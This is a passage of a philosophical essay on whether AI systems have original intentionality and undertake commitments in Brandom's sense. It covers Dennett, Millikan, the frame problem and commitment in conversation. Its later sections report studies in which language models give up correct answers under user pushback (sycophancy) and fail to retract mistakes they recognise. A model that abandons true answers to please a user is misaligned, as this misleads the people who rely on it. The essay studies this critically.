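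One can accept the comparison and still resist Dennett's conclusion. Derived content depends on someone taking a thing to mean something, and natural selection doesn't take anything to mean anything. Millikan can therefore say that our content is original, because selection produced it without an interpreter, and that a suitable robot's content may become original too. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind, but he denies that it fixes exactly what a state is for. A biologist who asks what the frog's eye is supposed to detect has to consider what would have been a good reason to design it that way. If "flies" and "small dark moving things" explain the eye's success equally well, Dennett thinks there is nothing further to discover.

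The same holds for a trained network. Suppose a company trains one to detect junk email and a bank later uses it to detect fraud, without changing its parameters. Flagging the same message might be a false alarm at the company and a correct detection at the bank. Dennett does not think this makes the network's content second-rate, since the drinks machine and the man among the strange horses differ only in how much else they can do. On his view, a language model that people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it has beliefs in the only sense there is, and it could be an interpreter in the same sense.

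### What each account requires

The table applies these accounts to the machines of 2026. The last column gives a judgement about what is plausible, because defenders of the same account often disagree about particular systems.

| Account | What a machine would need | Do present systems plausibly meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links (Dretske, Fodor) | A state with a lawful connection to something, and a way for the state to occur in error. | In part. Language models have indirect links to things through what people write, but Fodor's test may make their states about text. |
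| Function and history (Millikan, on mental states) | A state that persists because it carried information about something and so contributed to success. | Sometimes. The case is good for robots whose training depends on physical results, and for networks that track a board game. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend it to models that people rate for accuracy, which Grindrod and Cojocariu dispute. |
| Borrowed language (Evans and Millikan, as Grindrod applies them) | Words that the machine produces because of their use among speakers. | Probably, but this gives content to its sentences and doesn't show that it has thoughts. |
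| Consciousness (Searle, phenomenal intentionality) | Conscious states, or states that could become conscious. | Unknown. Fluent conversation is not good evidence either way. |
| No original content (Dennett) | Behaviour that the intentional stance predicts reliably and that simpler methods can't practicably predict. | Yes, for many systems and tasks. Their content is no more original than ours, and no less. |

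## Brandom's argument that language use cannot be programmed from simpler abilities

Most of what Brandom requires of an interpreter is practical ability, such as keeping track of commitments and noticing when two claims conflict. In the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he argues that there is little reason to expect a programmer to succeed in building these abilities out of simpler ones, which would be the natural approach. More than a decade later, language models that run on very simple operations became fluent, so either his argument is wrong or what they do with words falls short of using a language.

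### The thesis about artificial intelligence

Long division is an ability made out of other abilities. To divide 952 by 7, you find the largest multiple of 7 that fits into 9, subtract it and bring down the next digit. You do the same with 25 and then with 42, and the answer is 136. Anyone who can multiply and subtract can do this if they can also follow a list of instructions and use the answer to a yes-or-no question (is 4 × 7 more than 25?) to choose the next instruction. In an undated interview with Richard Marshall, Brandom uses long division to explain what he calls algorithmic elaboration. An algorithm is a procedure whose steps leave nothing to the judgement of whoever follows it. *Elaborating Abilities* (Brandom 2007) describes automata, the abstract machines of computer science, as elaborating abilities in this way.

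Brandom considers the thesis that language use, like long division, is an ability that an algorithm can put together from simpler ones. Each simpler ability must be one that something without language could have. This excludes a program with the instruction "decide whether the objection is a good one", because only language users can do that. The language must also be one that its speakers could have without having any other, which excludes a notation for chess moves that people explain to one another in English.

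Brandom accepts Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, as a test for sapience. But the test only shows whether something can talk, whereas the thesis concerns what the ability to talk consists of. A visitor from another planet might pass the test even if no algorithm could produce its abilities from simpler ones. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, according to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), although a short conversation requires much less than Brandom has in mind.

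The thesis would be true if an algorithm could combine simpler abilities, such as responding to red things with a camera or picking up a cup, into language use, whether or not the system contained anything resembling sentences. So the thesis also doesn't imply that thinking consists in manipulating symbols in the head. Many early researchers in artificial intelligence believed that it did, and Searle's Chinese room argument is aimed at them. Brandom thinks they were wrong to base their case on that claim.

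The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a different objection to the early research, that it required people to write down everything they know how to do as rules. Nobody can state all the rules for riding a bicycle in traffic. Brandom's version of the thesis avoids this objection because the component abilities can be skills that nobody can put into words, so he needed a new argument against it.

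### Fridgeons and the problem of relevance

Suppose Priya learns that the railway has cancelled her train. She gives up her belief that she will be home by six, and perhaps her belief that her guests will eat at seven, but she still believes that Lima is the capital of Peru. Anyone who uses a language must be able to revise beliefs this way, because keeping score requires it.

Priya couldn't do this with a fixed list of which beliefs bear on which. She can infer from her cancelled train that her guests will eat late, but that inference is no longer good if one of them has a key to her house. Philosophers call an inference non-monotonic if extra information can spoil it, and the earlier inference from fresh tracks to a bear was also non-monotonic. Almost any belief could affect almost any other, given the right connecting belief, and Priya doesn't have time to check them all.

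Brandom makes the problem worse with Fodor's invented word "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if Fodor's refrigerator is on at that time, so switching the refrigerator on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, including those in Priya's train. Fodor was arguing against the suggestion that a machine could save effort by assuming that an event leaves most facts unchanged. If facts about fridgeons count, switching on one refrigerator changes a vast number of facts.

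Banning such properties would not work, because some of them occasionally matter. Being the same colour as the car parked nearest the mayor's house usually doesn't matter, but it becomes important if a witness describes the getaway car that way. A speaker therefore has to ignore nearly all of these properties nearly all of the time, and still consider the right one when it is relevant.

According to Brandom, speakers face this problem because language lets them describe as many contrived properties as they like. A frog can't respond to whether something is a fridgeon, or to most of the other relations that a speaker can describe. So only a language user can sort the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones. Brandom concludes that we have no reason to expect an algorithm to produce this ability from abilities that a creature without language could have. Since every language user needs this ability,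 we have no reason to believe the thesis either.

The last step is the doubtful one. Somebody who can multiply and subtract but has never learned to divide cannot do long division, yet an algorithm produces that ability from what she can already do. Similarly, the ability to sort the relevant from the irrelevant may be impossible without language and still be made of parts that something without language could have. Brandom would have to explain why relevance is unlike division. He mainly points to the absence of any plausible set of parts, and he told Marshall only that there are "reasons for skepticism" about the project. That was a reasonable attitude in 2008, but a single working example could overturn this sort of argument.

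The hard part of ignoring something is being able to stop at the right moment. The frog ignores fridgeons without trying, but it couldn't take an interest in them if they began to matter.

Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, connect the argument with the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of getting a machine to consider only what matters in its situation. They imagine writing rules for two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar after work. Alan may suggest a beer unless he has to go back to work or Beto used to drink too much. If Beto then says he is happy to have water while Alan has a beer, the programmer needs another rule, and one more if Alan reflects that the work waiting for him is easy.

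If a programmer writes a separate set of rules for each type of situation, the machine has to recognise which type it is in. In another of their examples, some friends take a man out for his birthday and find that the restaurant has run out of his favourite dish, prawn stew. They should go somewhere else if their present was to be that dish, but they can stay if it was to pay his bill. A procedure for choosing the right description would have to look through all the possible situations, which the sets of rules were meant to avoid.

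Perini-Santos and Barth infer from their examples that no algorithm could make the choice, but the examples support only the weaker claim that nobody will ever finish writing the rules by hand. People do make the choice, and the examples don't rule out that something in their brains does so by a procedure nobody can write out. Perini-Santos and Barth themselves suggest that such algorithms might exist without anyone being able to specify them completely.

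### Elaboration by training

People do acquire abilities that no instructions could give them, and Brandom attributes this to training. A teacher gets a pupil to do something the pupil can already do, responds to the result, and uses it to choose the next exercise. After enough of this, the pupil can do something new. Brandom credits the later Wittgenstein with seeing how much of language depends on such training. Perini-Santos and Barth report that Brandom's examples include children learning to multiply once they can add, and going from drawing to other tasks that need fine control of the hand.

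In algorithmic elaboration, the simpler abilities are enough. Anyone who can multiply, subtract and follow the instructions will get the right answer to 952 divided by 7. Whether training works, by contrast, depends on how creatures of a certain kind happen to be made, and sometimes on the particular teacher and pupil, so two children may have the same piano lessons for years and only one may learn to play.

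Brandom argues that a language user cannot be programmed from simpler abilities. His argument does not restrict training to human beings, so it leaves open whether a machine could become a language user by being taught.

Engineers now produce language models by a process that at least resembles teaching, and Perini-Santos and Barth think the resemblance is close enough to show what elaboration by training is. During training, a computer repeats the same cycle of prediction and adjustment. If developers train one network on court judgments and an identical one on records of chess games, the two will end up with very different abilities, although the computer did the same kinds of thing in both cases. The resulting abilities also depend on the training material, so they can't be made up of the abilities exercised in training.

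This seems right, and it vindicates Brandom's distinction between the two kinds of elaboration, since the learning doesn't work like long division even though a computer carries out every step. But the finished network consists of a long list of numbers and a fairly short program for using them. An engineer could copy both onto a new machine, which would then produce the same sentences without any training, by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers in the order the program sets. Seen this way, training is a method of finding an algorithm that nobody knew how to write.

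### The dilemma from trained networks

A language model's algorithm combines operations that a pocket calculator can perform. If language models use language, then the thesis that Brandom doubted is true, so he could keep his conclusion only by denying that they use language.

Many philosophers still deny that current language models understand language. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026), for example, holds that understanding depends on normative statuses that these models lack, because the question is whether they undertake commitments at all. This supports Brandom's argument less than it might appear to. Brandom argued that an algorithm couldn't produce one particular ability, sorting relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. Suppose a model that reads about Priya's train mentions the dinner, leaves out the refrigerator, and changes its answer when it learns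 about the key. If it can do this across a wide range of subjects, then sorting by relevance wasn't the obstacle, even if something else prevents the model from being a speaker.

A defender of the argument might reply that models don't sort well enough. Perini-Santos and Barth point to image-recognition networks that learned to identify elephants by skin texture. Such a network can fail to recognise an elephant in silhouette, because it never learned when shape matters more than texture. Its developers can correct this mistake, but the network still won't have learned what to attend to in the next unfamiliar case. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that trained networks cover many more situations than hand-written rules do, but don't solve the frame problem.

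They add that existing models usually keep to particular domains, and that even OpenAI's GPT series does so because it tracks patterns among words and ignores what the words are about. This is hard to reconcile with systems that move from tax law to cookery in one conversation. The worry about unfamiliar cases is more serious, but it is a matter of degree. People also miss what matters in unfamiliar situations, and they can talk without judging relevance perfectly.

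Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on Brandom to deny that ChatGPT understands language. Following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, he suggests that relevance may be rooted in the human form of life, so nonhuman systems might never fully master it. One of his examples is Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. A person and Watson were both asked for two disciples whose names end in the same letter and are popular for babies. The person considered James and Judas but rejected them because she thought hardly anyone would call a baby Judas. Watson immediately answered "Matthew and Andrew", but it couldn't have reflected in that way. A language model can at least produce this reflection in words, so Watson's limits are weak evidence of what machines in general can do.

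Another reply is that the models' ability to tell what is relevant is really ours. People who write about cancelled trains mention dinner but not fridgeons. A network trained on their writing learns from sorting that language users have already done, which fits Brandom's claim that the sorting requires language. This is probably how the ability arose, but children also learn what is relevant from people who can already talk, and we don't say that the ability remains their parents'. More importantly, the thesis is about what language use is made of, not where it came from, so an algorithm would count against it even if the only way to find one was to train a network on the writings of language users.

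### Whether arithmetic is an exercise of abilities

A better defence of Brandom's argument is that the arithmetic inside a network isn't an exercise of abilities in the sense he intended. When you do long division, you multiply and subtract, and you can see how each step contributes to the answer. Your neurons fire when you talk, but firing them isn't something you do. Similarly, one could say that the computer's circuits multiply numbers while the model, if it does anything, answers questions, since no single multiplication is a step in working out an answer.

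Without some restriction like this, the thesis would be too easy to establish, and Brandom wanted it to be a substantial claim about language. If a computer could simulate a human brain neuron by neuron, every human ability would count as algorithmically decomposable, including the ability to appreciate Schubert, and we would have learned nothing about any of them.

But the thesis always allowed the component abilities to belong to something much simpler than the system with the whole ability. The early researchers wrote programs for computers whose circuits could do little more than compare and change electrical states. If nothing a circuit does can count as exercising an ability, their programs would have failed to confirm the thesis even if they had worked perfectly, and Brandom wouldn't have needed an argument about relevance to refute the researchers. That restriction would also rule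 out from the start Dennett's method of replacing a clever component with ones that understand nothing.

A person can also run a language model by exercising abilities in the same sense as when she does long division. Working through the model's arithmetic by hand, she multiplies and adds, and she follows instructions to decide what to do next. She may not understand the resulting sentences, but the thesis does not require the simpler abilities to involve understanding. Brandom could object that only a language user can multiply numbers, as opposed to producing the right marks. But producing the right marks is enough to run the model, and a machine without a language can do that.

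The defence therefore works better as a complaint about explanation than as a rescue of the argument. Brandom had a philosophical use for algorithms of this kind. If one existed, a computer language that could express it would be what he calls a pragmatic metavocabulary, a vocabulary for saying what people must do to use another vocabulary. Perini-Santos and Barth overstate the role of classical artificial intelligence in his philosophy when they call it foundational, because Brandom formulates the thesis about language as a whole in order to doubt it. He does rely on algorithmic elaboration for more modest purposes, such as explaining how people who can already reason about everyday things could learn to use logical words like "if".

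A trained network would provide such a description, but a useless one. If the model uses language, a printout of its numbers and program would specify abilities sufficient for doing so. The printout would run to billions of entries, and nobody could learn from reading it what it is to make a claim. Perini-Santos and Barth similarly observe that inspecting a network's numbers doesn't reveal which algorithms have emerged from training.

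They suggest looking for a less complete explanation. A job applicant rejected by a program doesn't need to know every calculation it made, only whether it responded to her degree or to her race, so that she can object. This is close to the purpose of *Making It Explicit*, where people state what they have been taking for granted so that others can challenge it. Such an explanation doesn't depend on breaking anything down into algorithms.

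### Brandom on neural networks

Brandom discussed neural networks in a July 2018 interview, which Frápolli and Wischin (2019) published as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*. He rejected Searle's view that intelligence without sentience makes no sense, and saw no reason in principle why electronic computers could not use language. He thought it would be much harder, though not impossible, for a group of computers to give meaning to their own messages than for a computer to join human practices. He said computers were already "second-class members of our discursive community", since people rely on them to report what human senses can't detect.

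He again named relevance as the main obstacle. To reason at all, one has to disregard considerations that might spoil an inference until somebody raises them, and he thought this would be very difficult to build into a machine. He acknowledged that neural networks had solved problems that explicit programming handled badly. He wasn't sure that relevance was the kind of problem they could solve, and thought people understood their own abilities too poorly to say. He was more tentative here than in the 2008 chapter, and treated the question as one that engineering could help answer.

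He had told Marshall that artificial intelligence researchers should take an interest in scorekeeping, and that one version of the computer game *The Sims* already used the idea to control its characters. If so, scorekeeping itself can be programmed, at least for a small world whose designers decide in advance what can matter.

Brandom does not appear to have published a view on language models since 2023. In his 2025 paper, Kublikowski thanks Brandom for comments, but the conclusion about ChatGPT is Kublikowski's own.

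## Whether language models undertake commitments

A user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". When she objects that the capital is Canberra, the model apologises and corrects itself. If a person had done this, we would say that he had made a claim and withdrawn it. Philosophers who accept Brandom's standard mostly agree about how the model behaves, but disagree about whether it has made or withdrawn a claim. They aren't disputing whether the word "Sydney" refers to the city. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, argues that a model could refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, so he turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

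### Conforming to a norm and being bound by it

In *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, the philosopher Mirco Sambrotta argues that language models can conform to the norms of inference without being bound by them. He agrees with the conclusion of the article he is discussing, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons". A model may make the right inference almost every time, but on his view it is in much the same position as a dog that always waits at red lights. If the dog crosses on red one day, it hasn't broken the law, because traffic law never applied to it.

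Sambrotta traces the difference to training. When parents correct a child who calls a cat a dog, they classify the word as wrong, but they also take the child to have claimed something and to be answerable for it. Developers, by contrast, adjust a model so that some sequences of words become more likely than others. He thinks that later training on people's ratings doesn't change this, and that if the model has mastered any norms, they concern which words follow which.

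He therefore calls a model's outputs simulations of assertion, and rejects two more generous descriptions. The first is that the model asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a press secretary does for a minister. He objects that in ordinary use the model speaks for no identifiable person or organisation. The second is that the model has partly learned to assert, like a small child. He thinks the child is already somewhat sensitive to the norms of inference, while the model responds to norms of a different kind. He has more sympathy for the idea that users engage in make-believe, treating the text as if somebody had asserted it. His own term for performances that have the form of an assertion, but in which nobody undertakes the commitment, is "degenerate speech acts".

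A physiologist could describe the child's learning as changes in the connections between neurons, without mentioning a norm. If the child can still be bound by norms, a statistical description of a model doesn't show that the model can't be. The argument has to rest instead on how people treat the learner. Parents hold a child answerable before she is fully competent, and this helps her become competent. Nobody holds a network answerable while adjusting its parameters, but users may treat the finished model that way, and Sambrotta needs a reason for saying that they are only pretending.

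Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, discussed the decision of *Nature* and two publishing-ethics bodies to bar ChatGPT from being listed as an author because it could not take responsibility for its work, even if it could contribute to the research. Sambrotta replied that nothing can contribute without being responsible, because contributing requires using a language, and anyone who uses a language is responsible for what they say. He argued that to hold something responsible, we must be able to correct it with praise, blame and punishment, and he thought that current machines could not appreciate these as rewards or punishments.

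That explanation fits poorly with Brandom's view, in which sanctions don't have to hurt. In 2026 Sambrotta writes that models lack both sentience and the capacity to occupy normative statuses. This brings him closer to Brandom, but he gives up the earlier explanation of why models lack that capacity.

### Who keeps score in a conversation with a model

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) looks for the explanation in the conversation. A person reads the model's output, works out what follows from it and decides whether to accept it. The output prompts her to keep score, which the model does not do. Fenoglio describes this asymmetry by three conditions: only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the results, and an output has no standing until people take it up. He holds that all three conditions would still apply with a more capable model but would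 be easier to forget.

The condition about correctness is hard to reconcile with ordinary use, because models also correct people. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model will usually object. Fenoglio can reply that the objection is just another output, which counts as a correction only if the user accepts it as one. But a person's corrections also achieve nothing if nobody reads or accepts them, so the need for uptake doesn't distinguish models from people.

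Accountability is a better candidate. A doctor who keeps recommending the wrong dose loses her patients' trust and perhaps her licence. If a model recommends the wrong dose, the consequences fall on the patient and on whoever put the model to that use. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and take away your entitlements. He concludes that no behaviour can show that a system undertakes commitments. He grants that models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own internal states, but regards this as a causal connection that does not change their position.

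Fenoglio is right that a position isn't a skill. However well someone plays chess in the park, she can't win a tournament she hasn't entered, though her skill may be a good reason for the organisers to admit her. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position he describes. If they could, his conditions describe how people treat language models now, which people could change without altering the models.

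### Ratings as sanctions

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) are more favourable to the models. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, they argue that inferentialism suits a model trained only on text better than theories that explain meaning by reference to the world. If its developers changed every "Apples are red" in the training text to "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would presumably produce the new claim, since its words depend on other words and on the people who supply them. Such a model can also connect words within a sentence. The network BERT, for example, strongly links "it" to "that" and "pig" in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy". Brandom likewise explains such back-reference by relations within language. But he would not fully agree with them, because he thinks that grasping "red" includes being able to respond to red things.

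Their claim about norms concerns the stage of training in which people rate answers. They interpret a bad rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense. In the usual procedure, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. If *a* is the score of the preferred answer and *b* is the score of the other, training reduces the quantity

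−ln σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

This quantity is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points more than the other answer and about 2.13 when it scores two points less, so the reward model needs a larger correction in the second case. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

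Such a sanction contains little, because the formula treats a rater's preferences the same way whatever the reason for them. A rater may prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true, or one answer to another because it is more polite. Hattiangadi raised this problem about Emma, whose blows didn't determine which of John's commitments she was punishing. A rating also changes what the model is disposed to produce but not its standing, since nobody bars it from talking about Australia afterwards.

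Arai and Tsugawa suggest that participants in a practice see norms where an outside observer sees only dispositions. This may be true, but it doesn't show that a model is a participant, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts at all. Their paper therefore supports inferentialism as a way of describing language models better than it supports the view that the models undertake commitments. Simonelli's argument for sapience without sentience goes further.

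### Adjusting to norms without owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks the answer depends partly on one's theory of meaning. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, for example, a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way by recognising that intention. Making this a condition of using language excludes the models from the start. Leighton prefers to ask in what respects they take part in language use. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that he meant Paris, Texas, a model can drop the Louvre and mention the town's replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. In doing so, it responds to a remark, repairs a misunderstanding and corrects its answer.

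Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, as distinct from norm-responsibility, which requires recognising oneself as bound. He argues that a model's outputs can function as commitments in a conversation, but the model doesn't own them. As evidence, he points out that a user who corrects "Sydney" and then starts a new conversation may get "Sydney" again. A model may also write out its reasoning and conclude that an action is right, then conclude in another conversation that the same action is wrong, without trying to reconcile the two. He gives no figures for how often this happens. He doesn't think adding a memory would be enough, because retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as treating it as binding.

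Brandom's own standard is less demanding in one respect, because the recruit who took the king's shilling was bound without recognising it. An inferentialist who follows Leighton has to explain why a model must meet a condition that the recruit fails. The obvious explanation is that the recruit could come to understand what he had done, but it is unclear whether Leighton thinks no machine could. He says better training won't close the gap, yet he restricts his analysis to current models and training methods.

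Starting a new conversation doesn't settle the matter either. A man who forgets overnight that he promised to help his sister move house is still bound by the promise, because he is the same man who made it. It is much less obvious what has to stay the same for a language model to remain bound.

### Which thing would be committed

Suppose a museum's website has an assistant called Milo. On Saturday, Milo tells Maria that the museum is open on Mondays, and on Sunday it tells Tom that the museum is closed on Mondays. The answers are incompatible, but it is unclear whether anyone has contradicted themselves.

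The same trained network may have produced both answers. But its parameters, also called weights, may be serving thousands of other organisations at the same time, and some users ask it to argue for a view while others ask it to argue against that view. If all its output counted as its own claims, the network would be committed to a vast number of incompatible claims and, by Brandom's rules, entitled to very few. Conversations also don't change the weights unless developers use them for further training. Maria's complaint would therefore not change the network that was supposed to be committed.

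More plausibly, each conversation has its own speaker. The model's earlier replies are part of the text from which it produces the next one, so Maria can challenge the claim about Mondays and receive a defence or a withdrawal. Tom has met a different speaker who disagrees with hers, as he might have asked a different guard. On this view, Leighton's user didn't get the same mistake from the same speaker twice. But Maria's speaker has almost nothing to lose if she stops trusting it, because nobody else was going to consult it. Its record is also unusually easy to change. Someone with access to the software could insert a sentence into Milo's earlier replies, and the network would continue as though it had produced that sentence, whereas a person could protest that she never said it.

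Milo, the character, lasts longer, since it could keep its name and manner even if the museum replaced the underlying model. Bad answers could also damage its reputation. But a character's commitments may exist only within a fiction. When an actor playing a doctor tells another actor that he has six months to live, the second actor has not received a diagnosis. This comparison supports the make-believe account, but it fits Maria badly because she actually plans her Monday around what Milo told her.

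That leaves the museum, which can apologise, correct the assistant and lose visitors. If the museum vouches for Milo's answers, they resemble the notice on its door. The objection that nobody identifiable stands behind a model's assertions doesn't apply here. It is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer doesn't vouch for each output about Australian cities.

Leighton assigns responsibility for harmful outputs to developers for how they train a model, to deployers for where they use it, and to users for what they rely on. This does not commit any of them to the claim that Sydney is the capital, just as a bus company may be responsible for hiring a careless driver without being committed to what he says about football. So a claim could circulate without anyone being committed to it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's notion of entitlement to explain the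 danger. If a model states a research finding more strongly than the evidence supports, readers may use the exaggerated version as a premise, and the model will never have to answer for the conclusions they draw from it.

For human speakers, the person who makes a claim is usually the one who can defend it and who loses standing if it was careless. With an ordinary chatbot, the claim and its defence occur within the conversation, but the character or the company loses standing. This seems a better reason to doubt that chatbots undertake commitments than the fact that they learned from statistics, though it applies to fewer systems. An agent could keep its records from one task to the next, and people could give it more or less important work depending on whether its earlier claims held up. The same system would then make the claims, answer for them and bear some of the consequences.

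### Two challenges to one answer

Experiments on language models often measure reliability, which matters whether or not a model undertakes commitments. Both a reliable thermometer and a neighbour's word can entitle someone to say that it is freezing outside, but the neighbour is supposed to have an answer if someone doubts her. She is at fault if she made the temperature up, whereas a thermometer that sticks is just broken. Unreliability doesn't show that she never made a claim, because people who contradict themselves or give in to pressure are still bound by what they said.

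Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried to test commitment itself. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read its short answer as undertaking four commitments: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", they also carry real dangers, and governments should therefore regulate rather than ban them.

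Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider, using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban, saying that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than ban them. Muhammad objects that if companies exploit lonely people, those people choose less freely, so Claude needed to revise its appeal to autonomy. The comparison also did not explain why regulation would be enough.

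In his other probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. But it discussed only what would follow if the data showed this, and never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how someone ought to revise a view without clearly revising its own.

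This is one exchange with one model. Claude might have answered differently if asked again, and Muhammad didn't put the same questions to other models or to people. He presents it as a small case, not a benchmark. Claude's answer also allows a more charitable reading. Someone who hears about unnamed studies from a stranger may properly reply, "If that's right, I'd have to think again." The claims are also not obviously incompatible, because something can comfort people in the evening and leave them lonelier after a year, though Claude's reply did accept that they conflicted.

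Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that others can later remind a person of what they said and hold them to it, whereas the continuity between Claude's three answers comes mostly from readers. If so, a plain retraction would not have helped Claude, because readers would also have had to connect the retraction to the original claim. His verdict depends much more on this social argument than on how Claude responded to the probes.

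### Answers under pressure

A larger group of experiments tests how models respond when a user questions their answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early result in which the question "are you sure?" alone changed 46 per cent of answers on average, across ten models and seven classification tasks. Later figures vary widely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions. Pushback without a reason flipped 0.8 per cent of the relevant answers for Gemma 2, 10.7 per cent for Mistral and 38.6 per cent for Llama 3.1.

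A single rate of this kind can hide opposite behaviours, because a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving up a correct answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two in about 760,000 trials with eleven frontier models. They replayed a question and an answer, added one scripted line from a user, and compared the result with the same conversation without that line. On questions with a correct answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any reasoning. The models that often yielded when a user asserted the opposite were not, in general, the ones that yielded when a user only expressed doubt.

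The effects were several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided. That is reasonable, since people also give way more easily when they are unsure. Pressure also pushed models towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, which is less reasonable, because being questioned about one answer is no reason to become more inclined to deny things in general.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the length allowed for a model's reply determines whether pushback makes it give in or correct itself, and suggests that even an uninformative challenge helps if the model has room to reason. *Not One Belief* (2026), however, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions repaired wrong ones. The results might differ because the models had different amounts of room to reason.

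Most of this concerns reliability. A witness who drops a true statement because a lawyer raises his eyebrows has still made the statement and withdrawn it, and Brandom's rules allow speakers to withdraw. But how the change comes about does bear on commitment. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" requests a reason for the answer without giving a reason against it, so a person who understands the challenge should look for support and change her answer only if she finds none. The model that worked the problem out again did roughly this. The one that switched without any working behaved as though the challenge were a cue for a different answer, although a nervous student may do the same.

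### Retraction and the demands of assertion

A speaker who finds out that she was wrong should withdraw her claim without waiting for someone to object. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested whether three small models do this, using wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when asked separate verification questions. It measured recall, the share of these answers that a model retracted, and precision, the share of its retractions that were justified.

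| Model | Recall, Wikidata questions | Precision, Wikidata questions | Recall, celebrity questions | Precision, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 90% | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 99% | 2% | 88% |

The models seldom retracted anything, but when they did they were usually right to. These are small models from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the systems of 2026. The more interesting finding is that the models could recognise a mistake without retracting it. We would call a person who did this stubborn or dishonest, and she would remain committed to the false claim. For a model whose commitments are in doubt, it suggests that judging an answer wrong is poorly connected to whether the model continues to stand by it, and keeping score on oneself requires that connection.

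Another experiment examines whether models treat assertion as placing a demand on the speaker. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. This puzzle is called Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, built such sentences from 200 propositions and asked twelve models whether a speaker called Robin was making sense. Like people, the models as a group accepted these sentences more often than contradictions but less often than ordinary sentences. The models evidently distinguished asserting a sentence from reciting it, because if Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering,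 compared with 6 for ordinary sentences.

The researchers then asked each model what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situation she might be in, given what she had said. In one type of case, she has good evidence for something but can't bring herself to believe it, like a visitor who has read the safety report on a glass walkway and still expects it to break. When choosing Robin's words, the models had her say only that the walkway was unsafe. When interpreting her words, they also treated "It's safe, but I don't believe it is" as something she might say. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and some models' written reasoning nearly always mentioned Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

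This bears more closely on commitment than a flip rate does, because it concerns what asserting something requires. But the speaker in these tests is Robin, not the model. A philosophy student might also judge the sentences by remembering what she had read about Moore, and she would still be committed to her own assertions.

The example of Anna's bear suggests a more direct experiment. An experimenter could have a model identify the animal in a photograph as a bear and draw several conclusions, then give it good evidence that the animal was a dog. If the model keeps score on itself, it should revise its claims as Ben revised Anna's score, without being asked about each one. The experimenter could then check whether the revision still held many turns later, or in a new conversation with access to the old one. Running the same test on people would show how many lapses we already tolerate in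 speakers whose commitments nobody doubts.

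## Whether machines attribute beliefs and meanings

A machine that never stood by its own claims might still be good at working out what people want and believe. Computer scientists have written programs that do a simple version of this. Some infer where a person is going from how she moves, and we can follow every step of the inference.

### Working back from actions to goals

A woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs the other way. An onlooker may think that she has changed her mind about where she is going, or that she has just finished an errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people reach such conclusions by running a theory of planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it, whereas the onlooker starts with the actions and works out which goal would have made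 them sensible. The proposal makes Dennett's intentional stance precise, since it assumes that people act more or less rationally. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

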